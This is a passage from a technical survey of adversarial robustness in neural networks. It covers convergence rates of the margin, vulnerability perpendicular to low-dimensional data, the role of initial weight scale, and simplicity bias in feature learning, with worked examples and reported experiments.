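| none | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$, size 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
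| $\ell_2$, size 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| $\ell_1$, size 10 | 9.8% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 40.2% |

Much of the gain already appears at $p=2$, where a neuron in the cluster model would keep its initial mixture of centres. So on MNIST, suppressing small responses may matter more than alignment. The attacks may also have become weaker. The attacks in the even-odd test follow gradients, and a high power flattens the activation for inputs at a wide angle to the neuron, which can keep an attack from finding a perturbation that exists. The improvement under three norms makes weaker attacks less likely to be the main cause but doesn't rule them out. Min and Vidal also report gains from pReLU on the features of a pretrained image network, where the data look more like separate clusters.

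### How fast the boundary moves

Even where training heads for the most robust classifier, it may take very long to get close. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran measured this for their one-dimensional case, with training points at $-1$ and $1$ and a network of two ReLU neurons:

$$\Phi(\theta;x)=\sigma(w_1x+b_1)-\sigma(w_2x+b_2).$$

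The output weights stay fixed at $1$ and $-1$, and the loss is exponential. Once the loss falls below one half, gradient flow converges to the best threshold, $x^*=0$. The implicit bias here favors the most robust classifier, so only slow convergence could still be a problem.

After both points are on the correct side, each neuron soon becomes active only on the point of its own class. With step size $\eta$, gradient descent then adds the same amount, $\tfrac\eta2e^{-(w_1+b_1)}$, to both $w_1$ and $b_1$, so $w_1-b_1$ stays constant. Their sum $s=w_1+b_1$ grows by $\eta e^{-s}$ per step, so it is close to $\ln(\eta t)$ after many steps. The second neuron behaves symmetrically, with $w_2+b_2$ staying constant and $b_2-w_2$ growing like $\ln(\eta t)$.

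Between the two points the output is zero at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The logarithms cancel in the numerator, which tends to half of the constant $C=(w_1-b_1)+(w_2+b_2)$. In the denominator they add up, so it grows like $\ln(\eta t)$, and

$$x^*\approx\frac{C}{2\ln(\eta t)} .$$

Unless the initial weights give $C=0$, which has probability zero when they are drawn from a continuous distribution, the margin approaches its best value at the rate $1/\ln t$ and no faster, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps.

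With zero biases, $w_1=2.8$ and $w_2=-0.3$, the threshold starts at exactly 0, the best position, and training then moves it away. The second neuron has the smaller output, so its loss has the steeper slope and its bias grows faster. The threshold reaches 0.20 by $\eta t\approx30$, then falls back to 0.15 at $\eta t=1000$ and 0.08 at $\eta t=10^6$.

Smorodinsky and colleagues proved a lower bound for starts near this one, with $w_1$ between 2.7 and 3 and $w_2$ between $-0.5$ and 0. From $\eta t=7$ onwards,

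$$x^*\ge\frac{1}{25+5\ln(1+4\eta t)} .$$

At $\eta t=1000$ the bound is 0.015, a tenth of the actual value in the example. They conclude that a standard random start leads to this slow regime with constant probability. But with zero biases and weights of variance 2, the standard scheme for this network, only about one start in 650 lands in that range. The $1/\ln t$ rate itself holds for almost every start that gets the loss below one half.

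They also ran 10,000 random starts with a step size of 0.05. In 2,368 of them the network learned to classify both points, and in the rest at least one weight had the wrong sign at the start. In about 10% of the successful runs the numerator settled above 1. Getting within 0.01 of the best margin then needs a denominator of about 100, which takes roughly $e^{100}$ steps. The median numerator is only 0.38, which puts the threshold around 0.05 at $\eta t=1000$ and gives 95% of the best possible margin.

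Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, since part of a larger network can follow the same dynamics. They also object that the 2025 theorem of Min and Vidal concerns gradient flow and so doesn't account for computing time. But the slow rate also appears in continuous time, where $ds/dt=e^{-s}$ gives the same logarithm, so it doesn't come from the finite steps. The theorem for pReLU also does include a time, of order $\ln(1/\alpha_0)$.

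The two results are compatible mainly because of the loss. Under the square loss, the output at each centre converges to 1 exponentially fast, so training does not depend on slow logarithmic growth. The theorem also shows only that the network comes close to $F^{(p)}$, not that the remaining error goes to zero.

The activation also affects how quickly a neuron aligns with a centre. For a balanced pReLU neuron attracted by a single centre, without noise, the equations for its direction and length imply that the sine of its angle to the centre shrinks in proportion to $\|w\|^{-p}$, whatever the loss. For ReLU, $p=1$, the part of the weights perpendicular to the centre keeps its initial size, as $w_1-b_1$ does in the two-neuron network, and becomes relatively smaller only because the rest grows. With $p=3$, the perpendicular part itself decays. Under the exponential loss, $\|w\|^2$ still grows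 only like $\ln t$, so late in training the angle would shrink like $(\ln t)^{-3/2}$, which is faster than for ReLU but still logarithmic.

Starting with small weights helps much more. When $p=3$, the sine of a neuron's angle shrinks by a factor of a billion as the neuron grows from length 0.001 to length 1, and this happens early, while the slope of the loss is still large. Small initial weights also help the two-neuron ReLU network, because $C$ is proportional to them. If the initial weights in the example are a hundred times smaller, the threshold never moves more than about 0.01 from its best position, although it still returns at the rate $1/\ln t$.

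## Data confined to a low-dimensional subspace

Small initial weights helped pReLU neurons align with cluster centres and kept the threshold of the two-neuron ReLU network near its best position. They also matter when the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace of the input space, as images roughly do. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) measured this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. In CIFAR-10, 98 of 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance, and in MNIST, 86 of 784 do.

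The theory treats an idealised case in which every input lies exactly in a linear subspace $P$ of the $d$-dimensional input space. $P$ has dimension $d-\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of unused dimensions. A perturbation perpendicular to $P$ moves an input away from all real data of either class, so it should not change the classifier's output, but after ordinary training even a short perpendicular perturbation often changes it.

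### Weights that training never changes

The network is $N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle)$. Each coordinate of $w_i$ starts as a Gaussian draw with variance $1/d$, which is the usual scale, and each $u_i$ stays fixed at $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$. Gradient descent, with or without random batches, trains only the $w_i$ on the logistic loss $L$. The gradient for neuron $i$ is

$$\sum_n L'\bigl(y_nN(x_n)\bigr)\,y_n\,u_i\,\mathbf 1[\langle w_i,x_n\rangle>0]\;x_n .$$

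Every term is a multiple of a training input, so the sum lies in $P$. Let $\hat w_i$ be the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$. Gradient steps never change $\hat w_i$, and it has no effect on the training loss because $\langle\hat w_i,x_n\rangle=0$ for every training input. But a perturbation $z$ perpendicular to $P$ changes the neuron's input by $\langle\hat w_i,z\rangle$, which depends only on the neuron's random initial weights.

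### Four points on a plane

In a simple example, the training points $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,-1,0)$ have label $+1$, and $(-1,1,0)$ and $(-1,-1,0)$ have label $-1$. They all lie on the plane $x_3=0$. A linear classifier whose weights start at zero learns $s\,x_1$, with $s$ growing during training. Its third weight stays at zero, so moving a point along $x_3$ doesn't change its predicted label. The decision boundary is the plane $x_1=0$, which is at distance 1 from every training point.

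Now take a network with four neurons. Two have output weight $\tfrac12$ and start at $(0.6,0,0.6)$ and $(-0.6,0,0.6)$. The other two have output weight $-\tfrac12$ and start at $(0.6,0,-0.6)$ and $(-0.6,0,-0.6)$. These are ordinary sizes, since the usual scale in three dimensions is a standard deviation of 0.58. The neurons form opposite pairs, and $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$, so the network initially computes $0.6\,x_3$. Training preserves the pairs and gives

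$$N(x)=s\,x_1+0.6\,x_3 .$$

The second term is zero on all the data, so training can't remove it and can only make the first term larger relative to it. When the output on a positive training point is 0.3, moving the point down by 0.5 changes its predicted label, and the nearest point on the decision boundary is 0.45 away. When the output reaches 3, the point has to move down by 5 to reach the boundary, and the nearest boundary point is 0.98 away.

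A linear classifier that started at $(0,0,0.6)$ would have the same flaw, but starting it at zero avoids the problem. If a ReLU network started at zero, its neurons would never receive a gradient under the usual convention that the ReLU has slope zero at zero.

### How short the perturbation is

With many unused dimensions, the leftover weights add up to a steep slope. Suppose $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active at an input $x_0$ in $P$. Melamed and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$ over the initial weights, the gradient of the output at $x_0$ has a component perpendicular to $P$ of length at least

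$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}} .$$

The typical length is $\sqrt2$ times this. If half the neurons are active and nearly all dimensions are unused, the typical length is about 0.7, so a perturbation of length 1.4 should reduce an output of 1 to zero. Inputs in this setting have coordinates of order 1, so their length is about $\sqrt d$, or 55 for $d=3072$. The perturbation is therefore less than 3% of the input's length.

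A slope at one point doesn't prove that the label changes, because neurons switch on and off along the way. The second theorem therefore uses a direction that keeps this under control. For an input with a positive output it takes

$$z=-\alpha\sum_j\operatorname{sign}(u_j)\,\hat w_j .$$

The inner product of neuron $i$ with $z$ contains the term $-\alpha\operatorname{sign}(u_i)\|\hat w_i\|^2$, of size about $\alpha\ell/d$. The cross terms with other neurons are only of order $\alpha\sqrt{\ell m}/d$, because independent Gaussian vectors are nearly perpendicular. If $\ell$ is much larger than $m$, the perturbation therefore lowers the input of every neuron with a positive output weight and raises that of every neuron with a negative one. Let $k'$ be the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to the prediction. Then a perturbation of length at most

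$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\,\sqrt{\frac d\ell}$$

changes the label, with probability at least $1-5(me^{-\ell/16}+d^{-1/2})$.

As with the attack on class averages, the same direction works for every input the network assigns to one class, and the opposite direction works for the other class. The theorem holds for any number and arrangement of training points within $P$, and it doesn't require infinitely long training. It applies to any input in $P$, not only to training points.

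The theorem's constants make its guarantee weak unless $d$ is large. With an output of 1, $k'=m/4$ and nearly all dimensions unused, it guarantees a perturbation of length 45, which is most of the input's length when $d=3072$. The guarantee gets stronger relative to the input as $d$ grows, because input lengths grow like $\sqrt d$, while Melamed and colleagues argue that outputs on the margin effectively stop growing around $\log^2d$. The theorem also requires $\ell\ge32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most eight neurons when 3,000 of 3,072 dimensions are unused. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a limitation of the proof, and the slope estimate, which doesn't need it, is probably closer to what happens in wide networks.

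### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$ instead of $1/\sqrt d$, the perpendicular slope is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$ with high probability. Choosing $\beta=1/(\sqrt2\,d)$ brings the slope below $1/\sqrt d$. At that slope, canceling an output of 1 takes a perturbation about as long as the input. For $d=3072$, this $\beta$ is 78 times smaller than the usual $1/\sqrt d$.

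Weight decay, which adds $\tfrac\lambda2\sum_i\|w_i\|^2$ to the loss, has the same effect gradually. With step size $\eta$, each step multiplies $\hat w_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, and no gradient from the data counteracts this. Over $T$ steps, this multiplies the bound on the slope by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. With $\eta=0.02$ and $\lambda=0.005$, which Melamed and colleagues used in one experiment, a 78-fold reduction takes about 44,000 steps. Both theorems bound the slope only at a single point, so they establish robustness less firmly than the earlier theorem establishes fragility.

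Experiments support the theoretical results. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions, and on MNIST images projected onto 32 principal components. They divided the initial first-layer weights by various factors and attacked 200 random points with PGD. Smaller initial weights increased the perturbation needed for attacks perpendicular to the data subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but barely affected the perturbation needed within the subspace.

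In smaller experiments, on 7 points along a line and 25 points on a plane, the decision boundary of a normally trained network passed close to the data. Using smaller initial weights or adding weight decay made the boundary almost perpendicular to the data subspace. The plots exaggerate the problem somewhat, because training stopped at an output of 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.3 the logistic loss is still 0.55, compared with 0.69 for a network that outputs zero everywhere.

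Min and Vidal cite this work to explain why their 2025 theorem for pReLU needs small initial weights, since the data in the cluster model are approximately low-dimensional. In their 2,000-dimensional experiment, the pReLU network whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.01 fitted all 20,000 training examples but was not robust.

The usual scale for this dimension is $1/\sqrt{2000}\approx0.022$, so the failing network started with weights 22 times larger than usual. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the usual scale fails. It doesn't isolate the leftover weights as the cause either, because large initial weights also disrupt the early phase in which neurons align with cluster centres.

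The initial scale affects other architectures too. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) varied it in graph convolutional networks, which classify nodes in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On the citation datasets Cora and CiteSeer, robustness depended on the initial weight norm as the paper's theory predicted. The choice of initial distribution made a difference of 5% to 15% at some attack budgets.

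### Does the flaw survive full convergence?

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) objects that this vulnerability comes from stopping training early. At a KKT point of the margin problem, each neuron's weights are a combination of training inputs, so they have no component perpendicular to the data subspace. This is consistent with the perpendicular component never changing during training, because the rest of the weights grow without bound and the perpendicular component becomes negligible in comparison.

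In practice it takes far too long. With a perpendicular slope of 0.7 and inputs of length 55, the output would have to reach about 39 before the perpendicular distance to the boundary matched the length of the input. The loss per example would then be around $10^{-17}$. Haldar and colleagues accept that the initial weights still matter in finite training but do not consider them the main cause.

They propose a different one, which persists at convergence. In their model, each of $K$ clusters lies in its own copy of a $q$-dimensional subspace, shifted by a random offset with variance $\tau^2$ in each of the $D$ input coordinates. With $g=D-q$ and classes of similar size, a perturbation perpendicular to the original subspace changes the label at a length of order at most

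$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{Kg\tau^2}} .$$

Under their assumptions $\tau^2$ is at most of order $q/D$, so this bound levels off as $D$ grows. The bound on the $\ell_\infty$ size goes to zero, as happens when a perturbation of fixed length spreads over more coordinates.

Their attack follows the signed sum of the cluster offsets. It closely resembles the attack on class averages and exploits something the network has learned. The offsets distinguish the clusters, so the data vary along these directions, unlike the directions perpendicular to $P$ in the work of Melamed and colleagues. This would explain why small initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly in the simulations of Haldar and colleagues, which had 100 intrinsic dimensions and a varying number of input dimensions.

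### Curved data and deeper networks

Real images don't lie in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when small perturbations perpendicular to a curved data set change the predicted label. Their proof doesn't directly apply to curved data. For example, a circle is one-dimensional, but its points span the plane, so no direction in the plane is perpendicular to all of them, and gradient steps can change the weights in any direction.

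The same is true of flat data with a little noise in the remaining directions, although slow learning remains a problem. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) considers classes that overlap along the main directions of the data and differ only in directions with little variation. Training converges much more slowly in those directions, so it stops at a classifier with a smaller margin than the data allow. Suppose one feature takes the values $\pm1$ and another $\pm0.1$. The gradient for the second feature's weight is ten times smaller, and the weight must be ten times larger to have the same effect on the output, so learning takes about a hundred times as long. But if only the second feature separates the classes, the data limit the margin to about 0.1.

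Depth is less of an obstacle than curvature. In a fully connected network of any depth, the gradient for a first-layer neuron is a combination of training inputs, with coefficients that depend on the later layers. The weight components perpendicular to the data subspace therefore stay fixed even when all layers train. But the later layers determine how strongly the output responds to these components, which the theorem does not cover. Melamed and colleagues trained all layers of a five-layer network on the 7-point dataset and saw the same behaviour as with two layers, including the benefit of smaller initial weights and weight decay. The optimiser also matters, because Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately and its steps can leave the data subspace.

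### More pixels with the same content

Changing an image's resolution changes the number of input dimensions but keeps most of the content. Haldar and colleagues trained a ResNet18 to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. They estimated the intrinsic dimension from the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours.

| Image size | Input dimensions | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
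|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 28.9 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 30.1 |
| 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 31.3 |

All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, averaged over 30 random seeds, but those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to $\ell_\infty$ attacks of up to 16/255. A classifier could avoid this added vulnerability on the same data by averaging each 5 × 5 block of a 320 × 320 image and passing the result to the 64 × 64 network. Averaging never increases the $\ell_\infty$ size of a perturbation, so this combination would be at least as robust as the small network is on the averaged images, and more robust than the networks that were trained at high resolution.

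Haldar and colleagues also added a grey border to MNIST images. Wider borders reduced the $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to fool a convolutional network, until the effect levelled off. Because the border is identical in every image, it can't create the cluster offsets in their theorem. The effect seems more likely to come from leftover initial weights on the connections from the border.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, repeated the resolution experiment on a larger scale, using several image datasets and a range of architectures, including some designed for robustness. As resolution rose, the smallest distortion needed for a given attack success rate fell, even though the volume each class occupies shrank exponentially, which on its own should make a robust classifier easier to find. Forcing a particular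 wrong label took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong label, and the difference narrowed at higher resolution. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of inputs a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise images and following the gradient until the confidence passed the threshold. From the samples they estimated the set's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the samples vary. For a CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, the effective dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real images of a class. Across 18 networks,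 those with lower-dimensional sets had higher accuracy under attack.

We would expect this if training constrains the network's output in only a few directions. But uniform noise already varies in all 3,072 directions, so samples that need only a small change to pass the threshold will also vary in all of them. When small input changes have little effect on a network's output, the samples must move further from the noise, which can lower their estimated dimension. Part of the correlation with robustness may therefore come from how Salvatore and colleagues drew the samples.

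## Data with one simple and one complex predictive feature

An image can contain several features that each predict its label. A white swan differs from a brown bear in colour, shape and usually background, and a classifier could rely on any of these. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit the labels with the simplest function that works, a preference known as *simplicity bias*. The class averages that ReLU neurons learn from clustered data are one such solution.

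To study this bias, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data from two kinds of feature. A *linear* feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single threshold at zero gives the label. A *banded* feature takes values in several separate intervals that alternate between the classes, so reading the label takes four thresholds with five bands and six with seven. Neighbouring bands are 0.2 apart, as are the two ranges of the linear feature, so each feature on its own allows a margin of 0.1.

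A typical dataset has one linear feature and 49 banded ones, all independent given the label. Shah and colleagues rotate the data randomly so that no feature lies along an input coordinate. They also build an image version, MNIST-CIFAR, which stacks a handwritten digit on top of a colour photograph. One class pairs the digit 0 with automobiles, and the other the digit 1 with trucks.

### Scrambling one feature at a time

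To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's value in each test example with its value from another randomly chosen example. The scrambled feature still takes realistic values but no longer predicts the label. They then measured the network's AUC on the altered examples. The AUC is 1 if the network's outputs rank the two classes perfectly and 0.5 if they rank them no better than chance.

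Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on data with one linear feature and many five-band features relied only on the linear one. Scrambling the linear feature lowered the AUC to about 0.5, which is chance level, in every network. Scrambling all the banded features at once left the AUC at 1.00 and hardly changed the distribution of the outputs. The same happened when the simplest feature had five bands and the others had seven, so the networks prefer the simplest available feature even when it isn't linear. On MNIST-CIFAR, where each image combines a digit and a photograph, four deep image networks relied on the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

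The networks reached 100% accuracy on the synthetic data once the linear feature was gone, so they could learn the banded features. They still relied on the linear feature when it was less accurate. In one experiment, 10% of its values fell in a region where they don't help predict the label, which limits a classifier that uses only this feature to 95% accuracy. Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks, choosing the best of 180 training settings for each. Test accuracy was between 94% and 95%, and it fell to 50% when they scrambled the linear feature.

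Adam and RMSProp (another optimiser with adaptive step sizes) gave the same result as stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The result was also the same with four activation functions, dropout, weight decay and initial weights between a tenth and ten times the usual size. Starting from a network that already used banded features helped somewhat, but after further training the network also relied on the linear feature.

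### Two ways to fail

A network that uses only one feature can fail in two ways. An attacker can push that feature across the network's threshold, which is easy if the margin is small. The feature can also stop predicting the label at test time, as colour does for a polar bear. This needs no attacker, and the input can change by any amount. The robust radius measures resistance only to the first kind of failure.

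Suppose a simple feature is $x_1=0.1$ for positive examples and $-0.1$ for negative ones. A complex feature is $x_2=2$ or $-2$ for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, so thresholds at $\pm1$ give it a margin of 1. Three classifiers label all of this data correctly:

| Classifier | $\ell_2$ radius | Accuracy with $x_1$ scrambled | Accuracy with $x_2$ scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| threshold on $x_1$ | 0.1 | 50% | 100% |
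| bands of $x_2$ | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| label of the nearest training point | 1.005 | 100% | 50% |

The third classifier has the largest possible radius, which is half the distance between the closest points of opposite classes, $\tfrac12\sqrt{0.2^2+2^2}$. The simple feature adds almost nothing to this radius. A classifier that uses only the simple feature has a small radius, and it also performs poorly if the correlation with $x_1$ breaks.

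Multiplying $x_1$ by 100 gives the threshold on $x_1$ a radius of 10, far larger than the bands of $x_2$ allow, and gives the nearest-point classifier a radius of 10.05. But the nearest-point classifier's predictions now follow $x_1$, so scrambling $x_1$ reduces its accuracy to 50%. The classifier that best resists attacks can therefore depend entirely on a correlation that may not hold.

In Shah and colleagues' main synthetic data, the simple feature has the same margin as each complex one. Their networks are fragile because they use only one of the fifty features. Moving an input from one class to the other requires changing every feature by at least 0.2, so a classifier that combined all fifty would have a radius of at least $0.1\sqrt{50}\approx0.71$.

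Another dataset was built to test whether adversarial training would make networks use the complex features. It has ten five-band features with a margin of 0.05 and ten seven-band features with a margin of 0.15. The best classifier withstands attacks of an estimated length of 0.62, and the best one restricted to the five-band features withstands an estimated 0.30. Networks with 1,000 units per layer learned to withstand attacks of up to 0.25 using only the five-band features. To withstand attacks of 0.3 or more, they would have needed the seven-band features, but training failed at these lengths and accuracy fell to 50%.

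On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.3 from about 0% to at least 98%. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs. Their table lists an accuracy of about 50% with the photographs scrambled, which would mean the networks relied on them, but this is probably a labelling error, since scrambling the photographs has no effect in their other tables. If the networks did ignore the photographs, the digit alone is enough for a very robust classifier, and the ordinary networks were fragile because of how they used the digit. The photographs would probably have added little at this attack size, which is almost ten times the 8/255 that fools ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

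### Why the simple feature gets a head start

Shah and colleagues proved simplicity bias for a two-layer ReLU network on a simplified version of their data. In this version, $x_1=y$, $x_2$ is $0$ for negative examples and $1$ or $-1$ for positive ones, and the remaining $d-2$ coordinates are Gaussian noise. After a constant number of gradient steps from small weights, the network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, and its weights on $x_1$ are about $\sqrt d$ times larger than those on $x_2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

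This factor comes from neuron alignment, where the pull on a small positive neuron along coordinate $j$ is proportional to the average of $y\,x_j$, with inactive examples counting as zero. In high dimension, the noise mostly determines which examples are active, so about half of every group is. All active examples pull the same way along $x_1$, which gives an average of $\tfrac12$. Along $x_2$, the examples at $1$ and $-1$ pull in opposite directions and nearly cancel. Slightly more examples are active on the side the neuron already points towards, which leaves an average of typical size $0.2/\sqrt d$. For $d=50$ this is 0.028, about 1/18 of the average along $x_1$.

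Ignoring $x_2$ reduces the achievable margin only slightly on this dataset. The simple feature alone has a margin of 1, the complex one alone has a margin of $\tfrac12$, and both together allow $\sqrt5/2\approx1.12$. Shah and colleagues add that their claim also holds when the simple feature has a much smaller margin than the complex one.

In the example with margins of 0.1 and 1, the simple feature's head start then depends heavily on dimension. With noise coordinates added, the initial pulls are 0.05 along $x_1$ and typically $0.8/\sqrt d$ along $x_2$, so the simple feature leads only above roughly 256 dimensions. The complex feature has time to catch up because the pull along $x_2$ grows with the neuron's weight on $x_2$, and because a simple feature with such small values takes longer to fit the labels.

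*Simplicity bias* may also appear on data without this structure. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) relates the features that networks learn when training starts from small weights to the extreme points of a simpler function of the data. This relation establishes the bias without assuming separable or nearly perpendicular inputs, but it doesn't identify the features.

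### When features change and when they do not

The head start concerns early training. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) studied the end of training in two regimes. In the *rich* regime, the hidden neurons' weight vectors change direction during training, so the network learns new features. In the *lazy* regime, the hidden weights barely move from their initial values, and the network behaves like a linear classifier on fixed features. The size of the initial weights and the scaling of the output determine which regime applies.

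Their data have one linear feature with margin $\gamma$ and any number of complex ones, all independent given the label. Each complex feature is $0$ for some negative examples, $1$ for some positive ones and $-1$ for other positive ones. They proved that if gradient flow on an infinitely wide network in the rich regime converges and $\gamma\ge1$, the final network in effect has two neurons, both of which depend only on the linear feature. The proof relies on Chizat and Bach's theorem that, under technical conditions, such training finds the global optimum of a margin problem in the weights.

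Values of 0 and 1 in opposite classes limit a complex feature's margin to $\tfrac12$, so the condition $\gamma\ge1$ restricts the theorem to simple features that are at least twice as robust as any single complex one. The network can still be far from the best classifier. With $\gamma=1$ and 49 complex features that each have a margin of $\tfrac12$, combining all the features gives a radius of about 3.6, while the two neurons give a radius of 1.

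When the simple feature has a margin of 0.1, the margin problem can favour the complex one. Here a neuron's bias counts as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, and the neuron's strength is $|v|\,\|w\|$ as before. In the example without noise, a network that uses only $x_1$ needs a total strength of at least $\sqrt{1+1/0.1^2}\approx10.05$ to output 1 and $-1$. The function $|x_2|-1$ gives the same outputs with a total strength of 3, so the network with the smallest weights must use $x_2$. If a trained network relies only on such a weak simple feature, training must have stopped early or failed to reach the global optimum.

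Morwani and colleagues prove a theorem about the lazy regime for a narrower dataset, in which the simple feature is $\pm\gamma$ and each complex feature is 0 or $\pm1$. If $\gamma$ is at least 7 but small compared with $\sqrt d$, swapping the complex features between examples never changes the predicted label.

They also trained networks with 100 hidden units on features from a pretrained ResNet50 and looked for the few directions on which predictions depend. In the rich regime, predictions for a two-class version of the image dataset Imagenette depended mostly on one direction out of 2,048. Accuracy was 93.1% on the original test data and 89.9% after they replaced everything perpendicular to that direction with values from another image. In the lazy regime, the weights did not concentrate on a few directions, but an optimisation procedure still found one direction that determined most predictions.

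A second network, trained without the directions important to the first, was also accurate and made different mistakes. Averaging the two networks' outputs resisted Gaussian noise better than averaging those of two independently trained networks. This is evidence that the directions the first network did not use contain predictive information, though random noise is a much weaker test than an attack.

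### Adam and the complex feature

Changing the optimiser changes which margin training maximises and can also change which features a network uses. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent and Adam on three Gaussian clusters. In one setting, the negative cluster is centred at $(-0.375,0)$ and the positive clusters at $(0.225,0.3)$ and $(0.225,-0.3)$. A threshold on the first coordinate separates the negative centre from the positive ones, while the second coordinate has three bands, with the negative cluster in the middle.

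Under gradient flow, every neuron provably ends up pointing along the first coordinate, so the decision boundary is the straight line $x_1=0$. Sign descent, which is Adam without momentum, moves a neuron as far for a small gradient along the second coordinate as for a large one along the first. It therefore turns half the neurons with positive output weights towards $(1,1)$ and the other half towards $(1,-1)$, and the boundary becomes $3x_1+|x_2|=0$.

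At these centres, the straight boundary has a margin of 0.225 and the bent one 0.308, while the best possible is 0.335. The theorems assume unlimited data in two dimensions, fixed output weights and a linear loss, under which well-classified examples never lose influence. The result for sign descent also needs more overlap between clusters than this setting has, but experiments with Adam gave a similarly bent boundary. In one experiment with limited data and the usual logistic loss, the gain in ordinary test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points.

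The gains were larger when a correlation from training no longer held at test time. In one experiment, a coloured patch in the corner of a digit image indicated the class during training, and Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues swapped the colours for testing. In their version of MNIST-CIFAR, the digit matches the label in 95% of training examples and the photograph matches it in all of them. They report accuracy on the worst group, in effect the images whose digit indicates the wrong class.

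| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with swapped patch colours | 66.6% | 86% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, worst group after retraining the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Adam also did better on the worst group in four standard image and text datasets. These comparisons test performance when correlations break, and don't show that Adam gives a larger robust radius.

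Shah and colleagues had found no such benefit from Adam. The random rotation of their data may explain part of the difference, because sign descent treats input coordinates separately. If the two-dimensional data is rotated by 45 degrees and the gradient's component along the simple feature is larger than its component along the complex one, both coordinates of the gradient have the same sign, so the step points exactly along the simple feature. The digit also predicted the label perfectly in the original MNIST-CIFAR, whereas it contradicts the label in 5% of the newer version's training examples, so a network can lower its training loss by using the photograph.

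The last row of the table shows that even the SGD network had learned a good deal about the photographs, although its output barely used that information. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which treats the top ranks as a network's most important features, also reports that networks generally do respond to the CIFAR half by this measure. This need not contradict the scrambling test, because a feature can be present in a network's weights without affecting the predicted label.

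### Transformers and input sensitivity

The architecture affects which functions count as simple. Transformers split an input into tokens, such as words or image patches, and combine them through attention. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured simplicity by *sensitivity*, which is how often the predicted label changes when random noise is added to one token at a time. Transformers had lower sensitivity than fully connected and convolutional networks on images, and than LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on text.

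For inputs made of bits, they proved a link with resistance to random noise. Let $S_{\max}$ be the largest number of single-bit changes that alter the output at any one input. If each bit keeps its value with probability $\rho$ and is otherwise redrawn at random, the output changes with probability at most

$$\tfrac12\bigl(1-\rho^{S_{\max}^2}\bigr).$$

With $\rho=0.9$ this is 17% for $S_{\max}=2$ and 46% for $S_{\max}=5$. In experiments, transformers were also more accurate than convolutional networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of photographs with blur, noise and similar corruptions. Training the transformers explicitly for low sensitivity improved their accuracy further, which makes it more likely that sensitivity itself matters.

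However, robustness to random noise is only weak evidence of robustness to attacks. For a linear output in 3,072 dimensions, the worst perturbation of a given length changes the output about 55 times as much as a typical random one.

Low sensitivity doesn't protect against broken correlations either. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues trained a small attention model on sequences in which two signals predict the label. In one version, three copies of a single token identify the class, and so does a majority vote among five other tokens, which is three to two for the correct class. Changing one token can flip the vote but cannot override three copies, so the rule based on the copies is less sensitive. The model used the copies, and its accuracy fell to 0 when the test sequences contained the other class's token instead. In another version, there was only one copy, and the vote was twelve to five.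 The model then used the vote, and its accuracy stayed high under the same change.

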